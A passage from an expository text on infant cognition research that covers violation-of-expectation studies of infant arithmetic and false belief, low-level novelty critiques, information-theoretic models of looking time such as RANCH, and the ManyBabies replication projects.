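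Her evidence from older infants is stronger. At about eight months, infants succeeded in Wynn's task with solid objects but failed with piles of sand or blocks that looked identical when at rest. The familiar display looked the same in both versions, so familiarity cannot explain the difference. In a task that did not use looking time, infants aged 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers into two buckets one at a time, and chose the bucket with two crackers over the bucket with one. They did so even when the experimenter waved a hand over the single cracker to equalise time and attention. Familiarity could still explain what five-month-olds do.

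As a direct test, Carey proposed running Wynn's experiment with and without the addition or subtraction, keeping everything else the same. Slater, Bremner and colleagues (2010) ran much the same comparison in *The role of perceptual and cognitive processes in addition–subtraction studies*. When the experiment included the arithmetic, 32 five-month-olds looked at the wrong number for 10.9 seconds and at the right one for 7.8. For another 32 infants, the experimenter's empty hand went behind the screen and came out empty, with the same timing as in the first experiment. These infants looked at the familiar number for 7.7 seconds and at the new one for 9.6, so a few seconds of exposure had not produced a familiarity preference.

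Slater and colleagues described the second result as a preference for novelty, but nothing had been added or removed, so the new number was also impossible. Infants who kept track of the toys would have looked longer at the impossible number in both experiments, as these infants did. Under either interpretation, the second result counts against the familiarity account.

Longer exposure can change the result. Slater and colleagues describe an experiment by Clearfield and Westfahl in which infants saw one or two dolls on eight trials before the addition began. The infants then looked longer at whichever number they had not been shown, whether or not it was the right answer. Moore and Cocas used a similar effect to make the familiarity and addition accounts predict opposite results. They let infants look at the initial display until the infants lost interest. An infant influenced by familiarity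 should then look longer at the other number, which is the right answer, while an infant who can add should still look longer at the wrong answer.

The 89 infants in this experiment showed no reliable preference overall. The girls tended towards the wrong answer and the boys towards the right one. Neither tendency was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Moore and Cocas suggested that girls mature slightly faster, but they had not predicted a sex difference, and Wynn had not reported one. A similar difference in their first experiment makes chance a less likely explanation, though the boys in that experiment also failed to show Wynn's effect.

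### Tracking objects without counting them

Infants might also notice a wrong answer without doing arithmetic. According to the object-file account, an infant keeps a separate mental record of each hidden object, with no symbol for "two", and notices when an object is missing or when one that was taken away is still there. On this account, infants do more than prefer familiar displays, but less than Wynn claimed.

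Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, used eye-tracking to compare all three accounts. The most useful case was 2 − 1 = 2, in which the hand removes the toy on the left but both toys are there when the screen drops. If infants like the familiar display, they should look at both toys equally. If they respond to the wrong total, both toys should attract more attention. If they track individual objects, they should look mainly at the toy that ought to be gone. In the subtraction group, 15 of 17 infants looked longer at that toy than at the other. When two toys were the correct result of an addition, only ten of 17 looked longer at the toy on the left.

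The hand had last acted on the left in both the addition and subtraction conditions, so a tendency to look where something just happened does not easily explain the difference between them. The results are good evidence against a familiarity preference but weaker evidence against Wynn's account, because an infant who noticed the wrong total might also look for the toy responsible. When one toy was missing after an addition, infants did not look reliably longer at its empty place, so the evidence for the object-file account comes mainly from the subtraction result.

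Whether Wynn's effect is real and what causes it are separate questions. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) pointed out that her first two results were only just significant. *Babies and math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) combined 12 studies and found that the effect was probably real, even after allowing for moderate publication bias, but left its cause open. The cause may change with age. *Large-Number Addition and Subtraction by 9-Month-Old Infants* (McCrink and Wynn, 2004) reported that 9-month-olds succeeded with numbers too large to track object by object, after controlling for total area and contour length.

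### False beliefs at 15 months

To understand that a belief can be false, a child has to distinguish what another person thinks from what is true. At around age four, children usually pass tests that ask them about false beliefs. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds without asking them anything, and the method has since influenced tests of language models.

The infants first watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then, on two further trials, reach into that box. A yellow box stood nearby. The infants then saw one of four events, and in three of these the toy changed boxes, apparently by itself. Finally, the woman reached into one of the boxes, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked.

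| Event before the test | Toy's final place | Woman's belief | Infants looked longer when she reached into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy stays in green; she watches | Green | Green (true) | Yellow |
| Toy moves to yellow; she watches | Yellow | Yellow (true) | Green |
| Toy moves to yellow; she is absent | Yellow | Green (false) | Yellow |
| Toy moves to yellow while she watches, then back to green in her absence | Green | Yellow (false) | Green |

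Infants may expect the woman to reach where she believes the toy is, which would explain all four results. The results would be the same if infants simply expected people to search for things where they last saw them, which doesn't require any understanding of beliefs. Multi-laboratory projects have since examined how well infants' false-belief results replicate.

In *False belief in infancy* (2014), Cecilia Heyes reviewed more than 20 such experiments and argued that low-level novelty could explain their results. On her account, infants look longer when the colours, shapes and movements of an event differ from those they remember. They had repeatedly seen the woman reach towards green, so a reach towards yellow was new to them, which explains the first row of the table. In the second row, the toy had just moved towards yellow. Heyes argued that this movement made a reach towards yellow less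 novel because the two looked alike, so the infants looked longer at a reach towards green.

Explaining the false-belief rows requires a further assumption. Heyes proposed that the woman's unexpected return disrupted the infants' memory of what had just happened, an effect called retroactive interference. On this account, infants in the third row forgot that the toy had moved to yellow, so they were in the same position as infants in the first. Infants in the fourth row forgot the toy's return to green but remembered its earlier move to yellow, so they were in the same position as infants in the second.

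Scott and Baillargeon's *How fresh a look?* rejected this low-level account. Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* also rejected it, arguing that it is inconsistent. The account requires infants to treat a moving toy and a reaching arm as similar shapes in motion, yet also to recognise the woman as an agent whose return is important enough to disrupt memory. This objection is not decisive, because a large figure that suddenly appears might distract an infant who has no idea that it is an agent.

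Heyes has a harder time explaining the timing of the interference. In all four conditions, the test began with a closed window that opened to show the woman. If her appearance always disrupted memory, infants in the second row should also have forgotten the toy's move to yellow. Heyes therefore has to assume that the woman's appearance disrupts memory only after she has missed an event. This is possible, but the assumption should follow from a general account of what distracts infants, not from the results it is meant to explain.

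*Cognition and Culture* also tested the assumption against a study by Kovács, Téglás and Endress, in which adults watched a cartoon figure and a ball that rolled behind a screen. In one condition the figure left, the ball came back behind the screen, and then the figure returned. If the figure's return disrupted memory, people should have been slower to report the ball when the screen dropped than in a condition where the figure had left only after the ball's last movement, but they were not. However, the participants were adults, and other researchers have disputed the study for unrelated reasons. *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* provides more direct evidence, finding no association between infants' susceptibility to interference and where they looked in anticipation during a false-belief task.

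Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that infants understand beliefs as adults do. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the agent with a newcomer who had not seen the earlier events. The 16-month-olds expected the newcomer to act on the same belief as the original agent. An infant who understood that beliefs belong to particular people should not have expected this. Low-level novelty could explain the result, since the movements were similar whoever made them, but so could a rough idea of where people search.

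### Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

Critics of rich interpretations often start from the simpler process. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan gave the classic version of this approach in 1894, for research on animals. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation when independent evidence shows that the animal has the faculty. Carey's argument from crackers and sand relies on independent evidence in this way.

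The canon is a sensible guard against a known bias. In a commentary printed with Carey's, Kelly Mix compared infant researchers to animal researchers who see human thoughts in other species. Allen and Bickhard (2013), in *Stepping off the pendulum*, describe how the bias can survive negative results, because researchers treat success as proof of an ability but blame failure on memory, attention or the difficulty of the task. Wynn and Carey both suggested that four outcomes had overloaded Cohen and Marks's infants. Their suggestion was testable, and it gained some support when Slater and colleagues used two outcomes and found no familiarity preference.

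The canon is less convincing as a rule about simplicity. Spelke argued that researchers should judge the simplicity of a whole theory of development, which has to explain how infants become adults who can add and understand beliefs. A theory that credits infants with very little knowledge or ability must explain more learning later. The low-level account is therefore not automatically simpler, but this does not show what a particular five-month-old knows.

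It is also hard to say which process is simpler until both accounts are specific. Carey observed that to show a familiarity preference, an infant must store a representation of one scene and compare it with another. If that representation includes the number of objects, the familiarity account already requires some of the numerical ability it was supposed to replace. Cohen and Marks had not specified what infants store.

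A low-level explanation is as elaborate as one based on belief when it needs a separate assumption for each result that the belief would explain by itself. Heyes's account comes close to this for the four conditions in the table, because it needs a preference for novelty, a resemblance between toys and arms, and interference that depends on the woman's earlier absence. In its favour, novelty preferences and interference are familiar from other research, and Heyes applied the same few processes to many experiments. However, she could choose, after seeing each result, which features counted as similar and which events were distracting.

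The low-level accounts are less consistent when taken together. Cohen and Marks assume that infants prefer what is familiar, while Heyes assumes that they prefer what is new. The Hunter and Ames model allows for both, since the infants in the false-belief experiments were older. But, as in the rotating-screen dispute, critics who can assume either preference can explain almost any result. Mix quoted a similar warning from Schöner and Thelen, who found in simulations of habituation that small changes in displays or timing could produce very different looking patterns. The warning applies equally to researchers who adjust a procedure until infants appear to show a belief.

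### Requirements for a fair test

For a fair test, supporters of a low-level explanation must state it before seeing the data. If the explanation is familiarity, they would have to say which display counts as familiar, how much exposure produces a preference, and in which direction. If it is novelty, they would need to measure how similar two events are without relying on how long infants looked at them. Researchers who attribute the belief to infants should also say what infants who have it would do, and which failures would count against their view.

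The test should use a case where the two accounts predict opposite results, as Moore and Cocas did by letting infants tire of the initial display. It also needs a check that the procedure can detect a violated expectation, which Wynn complained was missing from the four-outcome experiment. The result may still not favour one account alone. In a preregistered meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found that both kinds of novelty affect looking, so a test should vary them separately.

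Heyes herself recommended testing whether infants attribute false beliefs by giving them an experience that should change what they think another person knows. For example, half the infants could first wear a blindfold that blocks their view, and half an identical-looking one that they can see through. All of them would then watch the same scene, in which someone wears the blindfold while a toy moves. The scene would be equally novel perceptually for both groups, so an explanation based on perceptual novelty predicts no difference between them. If infants attribute beliefs, those who wore the opaque blindfold should expect the person to search in the toy's old location, and the others should expect the person to search in the new one. If the groups behaved alike, researchers would still need to check that the infants had learned the difference between the blindfolds.

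## What looking time responds to

An infant who looks for a long time at a box in mid-air may be surprised that it has not fallen, find the scene attractive, need more time to take it in, or expect to learn something by watching. Each explanation is a different linking hypothesis. The disputes over familiarity and novelty lasted so long partly because neither side had stated its linking hypothesis precisely enough to calculate its predictions. More recently, some researchers have worked out how an ideal observer would learn from the events infants see and compared the results with how long infants look.

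### Surprisal and information gain

Suppose an observer gives an event x the probability p(x) before it happens. Its surprisal, in bits, is:

surprisal = −log₂ p(x)

An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits, and a certain event has none.

Information gain measures how far the event changes the observer's beliefs. Let θ stand for something she does not know, such as the bias of a coin. Her beliefs about it are p(θ) before the event and p(θ | x) afterwards. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones:

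information gain = Σ p(θ | x) × log₂ [p(θ | x) ÷ p(θ)]

The sum is over every possible value of θ and becomes an integral if θ is continuous. The gain is zero if the event doesn't change the observer's beliefs.

Both measures describe an event that has already happened. An infant who is about to look away or keep looking does not know what she will see next. Expected information gain is therefore the average gain over the possible next observations, each weighted by its probability:

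expected information gain = Σ p(x) × information gain from x

A coin of unknown bias shows how the three measures differ. The observer starts with a uniform prior, so she considers every bias equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, her probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

| Tosses so far | Next toss | Probability | Surprisal | Information gain | Expected gain before the toss |
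|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Head | 50% | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 3 heads | Head | 80% | 0.32 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 3 heads | Tail | 20% | 2.32 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | Head | 50% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 989 heads, 9 tails | Tail | 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.0007 bits |

The first head and the head after 100 tosses are equally improbable, so they have the same surprisal. But the observer learns something about the coin from the first, while the later one barely changes her well-founded belief that the coin is roughly fair. After three heads, a tail has both higher surprisal and higher gain than another head. The expected gain from the next toss is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.12 bits. In the last row, the tail is very surprising but yields only a quarter as much information as the first toss, because the observer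 already knew that this coin occasionally lands tails.

Infants would therefore behave differently depending on which measure they followed. An infant who always paid attention to the most improbable thing might get stuck watching the pattern of raindrops, which *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives as an example of something random and unlearnable.

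The size of the gain also depends on which beliefs the researcher counts. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* defines the gain as the change in the predicted chances of a picture appearing in each of four places, not the change in beliefs about a hidden cause. By that definition, the first head yields only 0.08 bits, because the predicted chance of another head rises from one half to two thirds.

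Researchers who compare infants' looking with a language model's surprisal also need to know whether looking follows surprisal or something else.

### The U-shaped attention curve

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 seven- and eight-month-old infants animations of a box that repeatedly opened and closed. The box always contained an object, such as a toy fire truck, the first time it opened. After that, the object appeared with a probability from 0 to 1 that the researchers had set for that box. The animation ran until the infant looked away for one second or a minute had passed. The researchers calculated the surprisal of each opening using the ideal learner from the coin example, with "object" and "no object" in place of heads and tails.

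Infants were least likely to look away from events with a surprisal of about 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 42%. They were more likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very improbable, so the curve relating surprisal to looking away is U-shaped. The effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.049). An event one standard deviation from the average surprisal was about 5% more likely to end the look than an average event.

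In a second experiment, 30 infants watched objects pop up from three boxes. When the ideal learner also tracked which object tended to follow which, the figure rose from 5% to 43% (p = 0.00002). In both experiments, Kidd and colleagues had to account for how long the infant had already been watching, because very predictable and very improbable events tend to come late in a sequence, once the learner has formed expectations.

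A U-shaped average could still arise if some infants look away from predictable events and others look away from improbable ones. Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin, in *Rich analysis and rational models*, checked this by fitting a curve to each infant's data from the three-box experiment. Most of the curves were U-shaped. The individual curves are uncertain, and the method pulls each one towards the group average, but it correctly separated the two kinds of infant in simulated data.

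The same analysis estimated how well infants remembered earlier events. After seeing object A and then object B, the original ideal learner would give object C a 20% chance of appearing next, a surprisal of 2.3 bits. A learner with parameter values typical of the infants forgot so quickly that it gave C a 27% chance, or 1.9 bits. An event's surprisal depends on the observer, so researchers have to make assumptions about an infant's memory before they can calculate it.

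The U-shaped curve complicates the violation-of-expectation method because infants look longer at the less expected of two events on the left of the curve, but at the more expected one on the right. Kidd and colleagues used this to explain why infants sometimes prefer novelty and sometimes familiarity. Like the Hunter and Ames model, their explanation can fit either result unless researchers calculate beforehand where each event falls on the curve. Their experiments measured when infants stopped watching a stream of ordinary events, which does not show that infants would turn away from a physically impossible event.

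Information gain alone also cannot explain the right-hand side of the curve. For the ideal learner, less likely outcomes are also more informative, so an infant who looked longer whenever she learned more would keep watching at that end of the curve.

*A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation* (Karni, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the value of looking is information gain multiplied by "need", which depends on how often the infant expects to meet the same thing again. She has little left to learn about a common object and may never need what she could learn about a rare one, so she attends most to objects in between. The formula also produces a temporary familiarity preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new toy offers ten units of information and the infant thinks there is a 10% chance of seeing it again, so looking is worth 1. After a few encounters,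 the toy offers six units and the chance is 25%, so the value rises to 1.5. After many encounters, it offers one unit and the chance is 50%, so the value falls to 0.5.

Karni and colleagues showed that their formula could reproduce the shape of several earlier results, though they collected no new data. They argue that familiarity preferences depend more on the number of separate encounters than on total exposure. If so, the infants in *ManyBabies 5* may not show such a preference, because they see each picture in one continuous exposure before the test.

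### How the RANCH model works

An ideal learner that perceives each event perfectly has no reason to look at the same picture for ten seconds instead of one. Anjie Cao, Gal Raz, Rebecca Saxe and Michael Frank addressed this with a model called RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation). In RANCH, each moment of looking provides a noisy sample of the picture, so another sample can add information.

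The current version has three parts. The first is ResNet-50, a neural network trained to classify images, which converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers reduce this list to three numbers, so each picture becomes a point in three-dimensional space, usually near the points for similar pictures.

The second part is a learner that treats the pictures as examples of a single visual concept, with an average position and a spread in that space. Each sample gives the current picture's position plus random error, and the learner uses it to update its beliefs about the concept.

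The third part is a rule for when to stop. After every sample, the program calculates the expected information gain from one more, and compares it with a fixed amount that stands for whatever the rest of the room has to offer. Cao, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *Habituation Reflects Optimal Exploration Over Noisy Perceptual Samples*, used a simple version of this rule:

chance of looking away = gain expected elsewhere ÷ (gain expected from the next sample + gain expected elsewhere)

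The best-fitting value for the expected gain from looking elsewhere was 0.01. If the expected gain from the next sample is 0.03, the chance of looking away is 25%, and it rises to 50% when that gain falls to 0.01. The number of samples represents looking time. Repeated exposure lowers the expected gain and so produces habituation, while a new picture gives the learner more to find out and produces dishabituation.

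In that 2023 study, 380 adults pressed a key to move through a series of animated creatures at their own pace. The researchers represented each creature in the model by six features they chose by hand. They also ran versions in which surprisal or information gain replaced expected information gain in the stopping rule. All three versions matched the adults' viewing times about equally well, with correlations of 0.92 or 0.93. The correlation was 0.21 for a version that did not learn and 0.50 for one without perceptual noise. So the adults' data supported learning from noisy samples, but did not show which of the three measures governed looking.

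### Testing RANCH on infants

*A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* reports tests of the version that works from images. In the first test, 103 infants aged seven to ten months watched animated animals over a video call. In each five-second sequence, curtains opened to reveal an animal and then closed. Infants saw this sequence between zero and nine times. The curtains then opened on either the same animal or a new one, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked.

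The more often infants had seen an animal, the less they looked at it in the test. After eight or nine exposures, they looked longer at a new animal than at the familiar one. In a similar experiment, 470 adults who pressed a key to move on also looked less at something as it was repeated and longer when something new appeared.

RANCH reproduced these patterns. Expected information gain and information gain fitted about equally well. Surprisal fitted worse for both infants and adults, mainly because it did not match how they looked at familiar animals. This may be because each noisy sample of a picture is still somewhat unpredictable however well a learner knows the picture, like the toss of a coin known to be fair. Surprisal therefore never falls very low, whereas the information gain from each sample shrinks towards zero, as infants' interest did. Surprisal had fitted the adults' data well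 in 2023, so its disadvantage may depend on how the model represents the pictures and what it has to learn from them.

Neither infants nor adults showed a familiarity preference after any amount of exposure. This is a difficulty for Karni and colleagues, who expect such a preference when each exposure is a separate encounter, as the curtains ensured. They could answer that the preference was too brief to detect with such simple animals as stimuli. The result is weaker evidence about the five-month-olds in the rotating-screen experiment, because on the Hunter and Ames model these older infants may have passed through the familiarity stage within the first exposure. The researchers also mention a pilot study with other pictures that produced no replicable habituation and no consistent preference in either direction. They then chose more appealing pictures.

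### Graded responses to change

The second experiment tested whether infants look longer when the change is greater. The 123 infants saw one animal eight or nine times. In the test, they saw either the same animal again or a display with one change: the animal faced the other way, a different animal appeared, there were two animals instead of one, or a fruit or vegetable replaced the animal.

Infants looked longer at the fruit or vegetable (p = 0.002) and at the pair of animals (p = 0.001) than at the familiar animal. The evidence that they looked longer at a different animal was weaker (p = 0.078), and turning the familiar animal round made no detectable difference (p = 0.51). A statistical model that distinguished the kinds of change fitted the data better than one that distinguished only old from new (p = 0.031). Another 35 infants, who saw single animals, pairs and vegetables without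 prior exposure, looked at all three for about the same time, so the vegetables and pairs were not simply more attractive.

With the settings that had worked best in the first experiment, RANCH accounted for 66% of the variation in infants' looking times and 72% in those of 468 adults. But infants looked longer at a change in number than at a change of animal, and the model predicted the opposite. Cao, Raz and colleagues (2024) had already examined the adults' data in *Predicting graded dishabituation in a rational learning model using perceptual stimulus embeddings*. The adults' looking times did not follow the order that the researchers had predicted in advance. Once the kind of change was taken into account, the distance between two pictures in the embedding space did not predict how long adults looked at the new one.

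RANCH's most interesting failure may be that it did not predict how strongly infants responded to number. The model has no representation of how many objects a picture contains, and responds only to the visual difference between one animal and two. The researchers suggest that the infants looked longer than it predicted because they are sensitive to number itself. A model of low-level novelty could therefore serve as a baseline, and researchers would need a richer explanation only for looking that exceeds it. But the baseline has to be accurate, and RANCH also misjudged the infants' response to a change of animal.

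### The reviewers' objections

A reviewer of *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* objected that the researchers had not formally tested its model, RANCH, against rival theories. The researchers replied that the rivals were too vague to test. They had tried to build a working version of the U-shaped account, but it had too many adjustable parts, including the exact shape of the curve. That account can predict a novelty preference, a familiarity preference or no preference, depending on how surprising the pictures are at the start. This is a fair criticism of the rivals, but RANCH was still compared mainly with altered versions of itself.

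The same reviewer asked whether the experiments could distinguish expected information gain from information gain, and the researchers agreed that they could not. These are different psychological explanations, since an infant might keep looking because she expects to learn something or because she has just learned something. The reviewer also asked what result would count against the model, given its errors on number and identity. The researchers warned against reading much into one condition because infants' looking times vary so much. That caution is sensible, but it applies equally to their suggestion that the number result reveals a sensitivity to number.

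The other reviewer pointed out that infants who hear a stream of made-up words have more to learn than infants who watch one animal, and may be more likely to show a familiarity preference. In response, the researchers limited their claims to visual habituation.

The model's success also depends on how the image embeddings are scaled. At their original scale, RANCH took more samples of familiar animals than of new ones, the reverse of what infants did. The researchers attribute this to their method of calculation, which becomes unreliable when the numbers approach the edge of a fixed grid, so they shrank the embeddings to fit. The learner's settings carried over from one experiment to the next, but the researchers had to shrink the embeddings further for the second experiment, so the prediction was not entirely free of adjustment.

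### When surprise is not improbability

These experiments show that infants do not always look longer at less probable events, which affects what a researcher can conclude from a violation-of-expectation experiment. They do not establish that infants look in order to gain information.

Suppose an infant is almost certain that unsupported boxes fall. A box that stays in mid-air has a high surprisal for her. But if she treats it as a rare exception, like one tail after 989 heads, her beliefs change very little, and if she looks in order to learn, she may soon turn away. A younger infant with no firm expectation could learn more from the same event and look longer. The older infant may also look longer if she takes the event as a sign that this box is special, because then she has a lot to find out. Equal looking at two events is therefore weak evidence that an infant lacks an expectation, and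 longer looking doesn't measure how strong her expectation is. To predict how long she will look, a researcher has to specify which possibilities she is considering as well as what she expects.

Pupil responses present the same problem as looking time. *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* examined schoolchildren's pupil responses while they learned about water displacement. Some children predicted each result, while others gave their judgement only afterwards. The researchers calculated both surprisal and information gain from each child's beliefs. The pupil response, which they describe as a response to surprise, was related to information gain, and only in children who had made a prediction first.

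## Replication and converging measures in infant research

Explaining why infants look longer at an event is only worthwhile if other laboratories can reproduce the result. Violation-of-expectation experiments typically test 16 to 24 infants, so few that chance can produce a false effect or exaggerate a real one. In 2015, researchers founded the ManyBabies Consortium to run the same infant study in many laboratories at once. Some members reviewed its first decade in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). Only one of the first four projects clearly supported the finding it set out to test.

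| Project | Claim | Measure | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManyBabies 1 | Infants prefer infant-directed speech | Looking while speech plays | 67 laboratories | Supported |
| ManyBabies 2 | Toddlers anticipate an agent's action from what it knows | Looks before the agent acts | 521 toddlers, 703 adults | Adults did; toddlers did not as predicted |
| ManyBabies 3 | Infants learn abstract rules from speech | Looking while test sequences play | 30 laboratories, 650 infants analysed | No effect |
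| ManyBabies 4 | Infants prefer helpers to hinderers | Reaching for a character | 37 laboratories | Not supported |

### Speech, knowledge and helpers

Infant-directed speech is the high-pitched, melodic way adults in most cultures talk to babies. Overall, infants in ManyBabies 1 preferred it to ordinary adult speech, although some laboratories found a strong preference, others almost none, and a few the reverse. The preference was stronger in infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings. The claim was modest, because preferring a kind of speech does not imply any particular belief.

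ManyBabies 2 used anticipatory looking, in which researchers record where a child looks before something happens. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* describes an influential study of this kind, in which most of the 20 two-year-olds looked towards the window through which an agent with a false belief should reach. ManyBabies 2 tested a more basic distinction, between an agent that knows something and one that does not. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues reported that adults looked differently in the two cases, but that toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not show the predicted difference.

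The researchers left open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or the task failed to reveal it. The result is a problem for the view that toddlers track false beliefs, because toddlers who can do that should also be able to tell knowledge from ignorance. However, toddlers may have less to anticipate when an agent is ignorant, because an ignorant agent might search anywhere, while a mistaken one should search in a particular wrong place.

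ManyBabies 4 tested a 2007 finding that infants of six and ten months, after watching a puppet try to climb a hill, tended to reach for the character that had pushed it up rather than the one that had pushed it down. Critics suggested that infants liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared bouncing with a social cue, the climber's gaze towards its goal, and concluded that the gaze mattered more.

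The 37 laboratories did not find the predicted preference for helpers. McMillan and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the original claim, the method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. An earlier replication, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), had also failed to find the preference, even though Hamlin had advised on the procedure. In that study, 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. With so few infants, the true proportion could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

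More recently, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a preference for helpers when researchers measured looking instead of reaching. That study also used a different scene, in which the characters helped or hindered with a ball, so the measure may not explain the difference in results.

### ManyBabies 3 and abstract rules

In 1999, Gary Marcus and his co-workers reported that seven-month-olds can learn abstract rules. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences that all followed one pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then heard new syllables in both patterns and listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before. Since the syllables were new, the infants seemed to have learned the pattern and not just the sounds.

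Across three experiments, 46 of 48 infants showed this preference. The effect sizes were 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 standard deviations. In a later meta-analysis of 91 studies, the average effect was 0.25, and about 0.4 for speech and other meaningful material.

Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants between five and 12 months old and analysed data from 650. Across the 12 test trials, the infants looked for an average of 6.03 seconds during sequences that followed the rule and 6.07 seconds during sequences that broke it. The confidence interval includes a difference of roughly 3% in favour of the rule-breaking sequences. In the first of the 1999 experiments, the difference was 40%.

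The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The narrow confidence interval is better evidence than this Bayes factor, which depends on which effects the researchers considered plausible beforehand. They used a flat prior, which gives enormous effects as much weight as small ones and so favours the conclusion that there is no effect.

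Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect, about as many as chance would produce, and the results varied no more between laboratories than sampling error would predict. The infants' age, their exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking made no detectable difference to the results.

Small samples may explain much of the fall in effect size from about 1 to 0.25. With 16 infants, a difference has to be about half a standard deviation to reach significance. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be too high even when the effect is real. The same bias could have inflated the meta-analysis, but its studies used many kinds of material, including pictures and tones, whereas ManyBabies 3 tested only one.

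### What a null result in a changed procedure shows

ManyBabies 3 changed several features of the 1999 experiments. The researchers replaced synthesised syllables with recordings of natural speech, chose sounds that many languages share, and matched the syllables' pitch, length and loudness. In 11 of the 16 original ABA training sequences, the A and B syllables had the same vowel or consonant, and the researchers avoided this overlap in the new sequences. Most laboratories used a single screen, whereas the original infants had turned their heads towards lights.

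Several of these changes should have made the pattern easier to hear. An infant who learns a rule about any A and any B should also be able to apply it to new sounds. The result therefore counts against the broad claim that infants readily learn such rules from speech, though it can't show what the 48 infants in the 1999 study did. The 19 infants in ManyBabies 3 who most closely matched the originals in age, language and procedure showed no effect, but they were too few to be conclusive.

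A separate Dutch study used the original recordings and procedure with 96 seven-month-olds and also found no effect. The sounds were English and the infants lived in a Dutch-speaking country, so one could still argue that the effect requires both the original sounds and infants who are learning English. But an effect that limited would lack most of what made the 1999 result interesting.

Infants may also have learned the pattern even though they looked equally at both on average, because some may have preferred the familiar pattern and others the new one. Visser and colleagues had planned to let this preference vary between infants in their main analysis, but dropped that part because the statistical model could not produce a stable estimate. Age had no effect on the preference, so a simple shift with age from preferring the familiar pattern to preferring the new one is unlikely.

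The procedure also lacked a test that infants were known to pass. Looking times fell from over seven seconds on the first trial to about five on the last, so the infants were losing interest as expected. That decline doesn't show that they would have looked longer at a violation of a rule they had learned. Wynn made a similar complaint about the four-outcome addition experiment.

### Robustness, reliability and validity

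McMillan and colleagues distinguish between robustness, reliability and validity. An effect is robust if it appears across laboratories and groups of infants. A measure is reliable if the same infant responds similarly on different occasions. An interpretation is valid if the response reflects what researchers say it reflects.

The ManyBabies projects mainly tested robustness, and none of the first four compared a possible event with an impossible one. Raz, Piccolo and colleagues made that comparison in *An Asynchronous, Hands-Off Workflow for Looking Time Experiments With Infants* (2024), repeating four classic violation-of-expectation experiments with 134 infants over video calls. The infants looked longer when a character took an inefficient route, when it abandoned its earlier goal, and when an object floated in mid-air. They did not look longer when a fan seemed to rotate through a solid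 object. Of the four, the fan experiment is the closest to the rotating-screen experiment.

This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The three successes had p-values between 0.016 and 0.045 on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Another online study had also failed to find the solidity effect, but a recent laboratory study succeeded. Infants may therefore find such events harder to interpret on a screen.

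A measure can produce a robust group effect and still be unreliable for distinguishing one infant from another. Suppose every infant has a 60% chance of preferring infant-directed speech on any given day. In a large sample, about 60% will prefer it on Monday and about 60% on Tuesday, but an infant's choice on Monday won't help predict her choice on Tuesday.

The actual preference measure has a similar weakness. A large preregistered study in 2024 found limited evidence of test-retest reliability, meaning agreement between an infant's results on two occasions. Another study found no link between infants' preference for infant-directed speech and their later vocabulary, but McMillan and colleagues caution that low reliability makes this result hard to interpret. The usual formula shows why:

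measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the reliabilities were 0.2 for the preference and 0.8 for vocabulary, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.2.

Some violation-of-expectation measures may do better. Margoni and colleagues describe a study in which the infants who responded most strongly at 11 months to an object passing through a barrier also responded most strongly at 17 months to an unsupported object. Their responses at 17 months predicted how curious about explanations their parents judged them to be at age three. Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that only a few studies have reported individual differences of this kind.

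A larger sample reduces random error but does not remove a confound. Suppose infants look an average of two seconds longer at an impossible event only because it contains more movement. If this difference varies across infants with a standard deviation of six seconds, the standard error is 1.5 seconds with 16 infants and 0.15 seconds with 1,600. The larger study measures the effect of movement more precisely, but researchers who attribute that effect to surprise will only become more confident in the wrong explanation.

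### Social looking and pupil dilation

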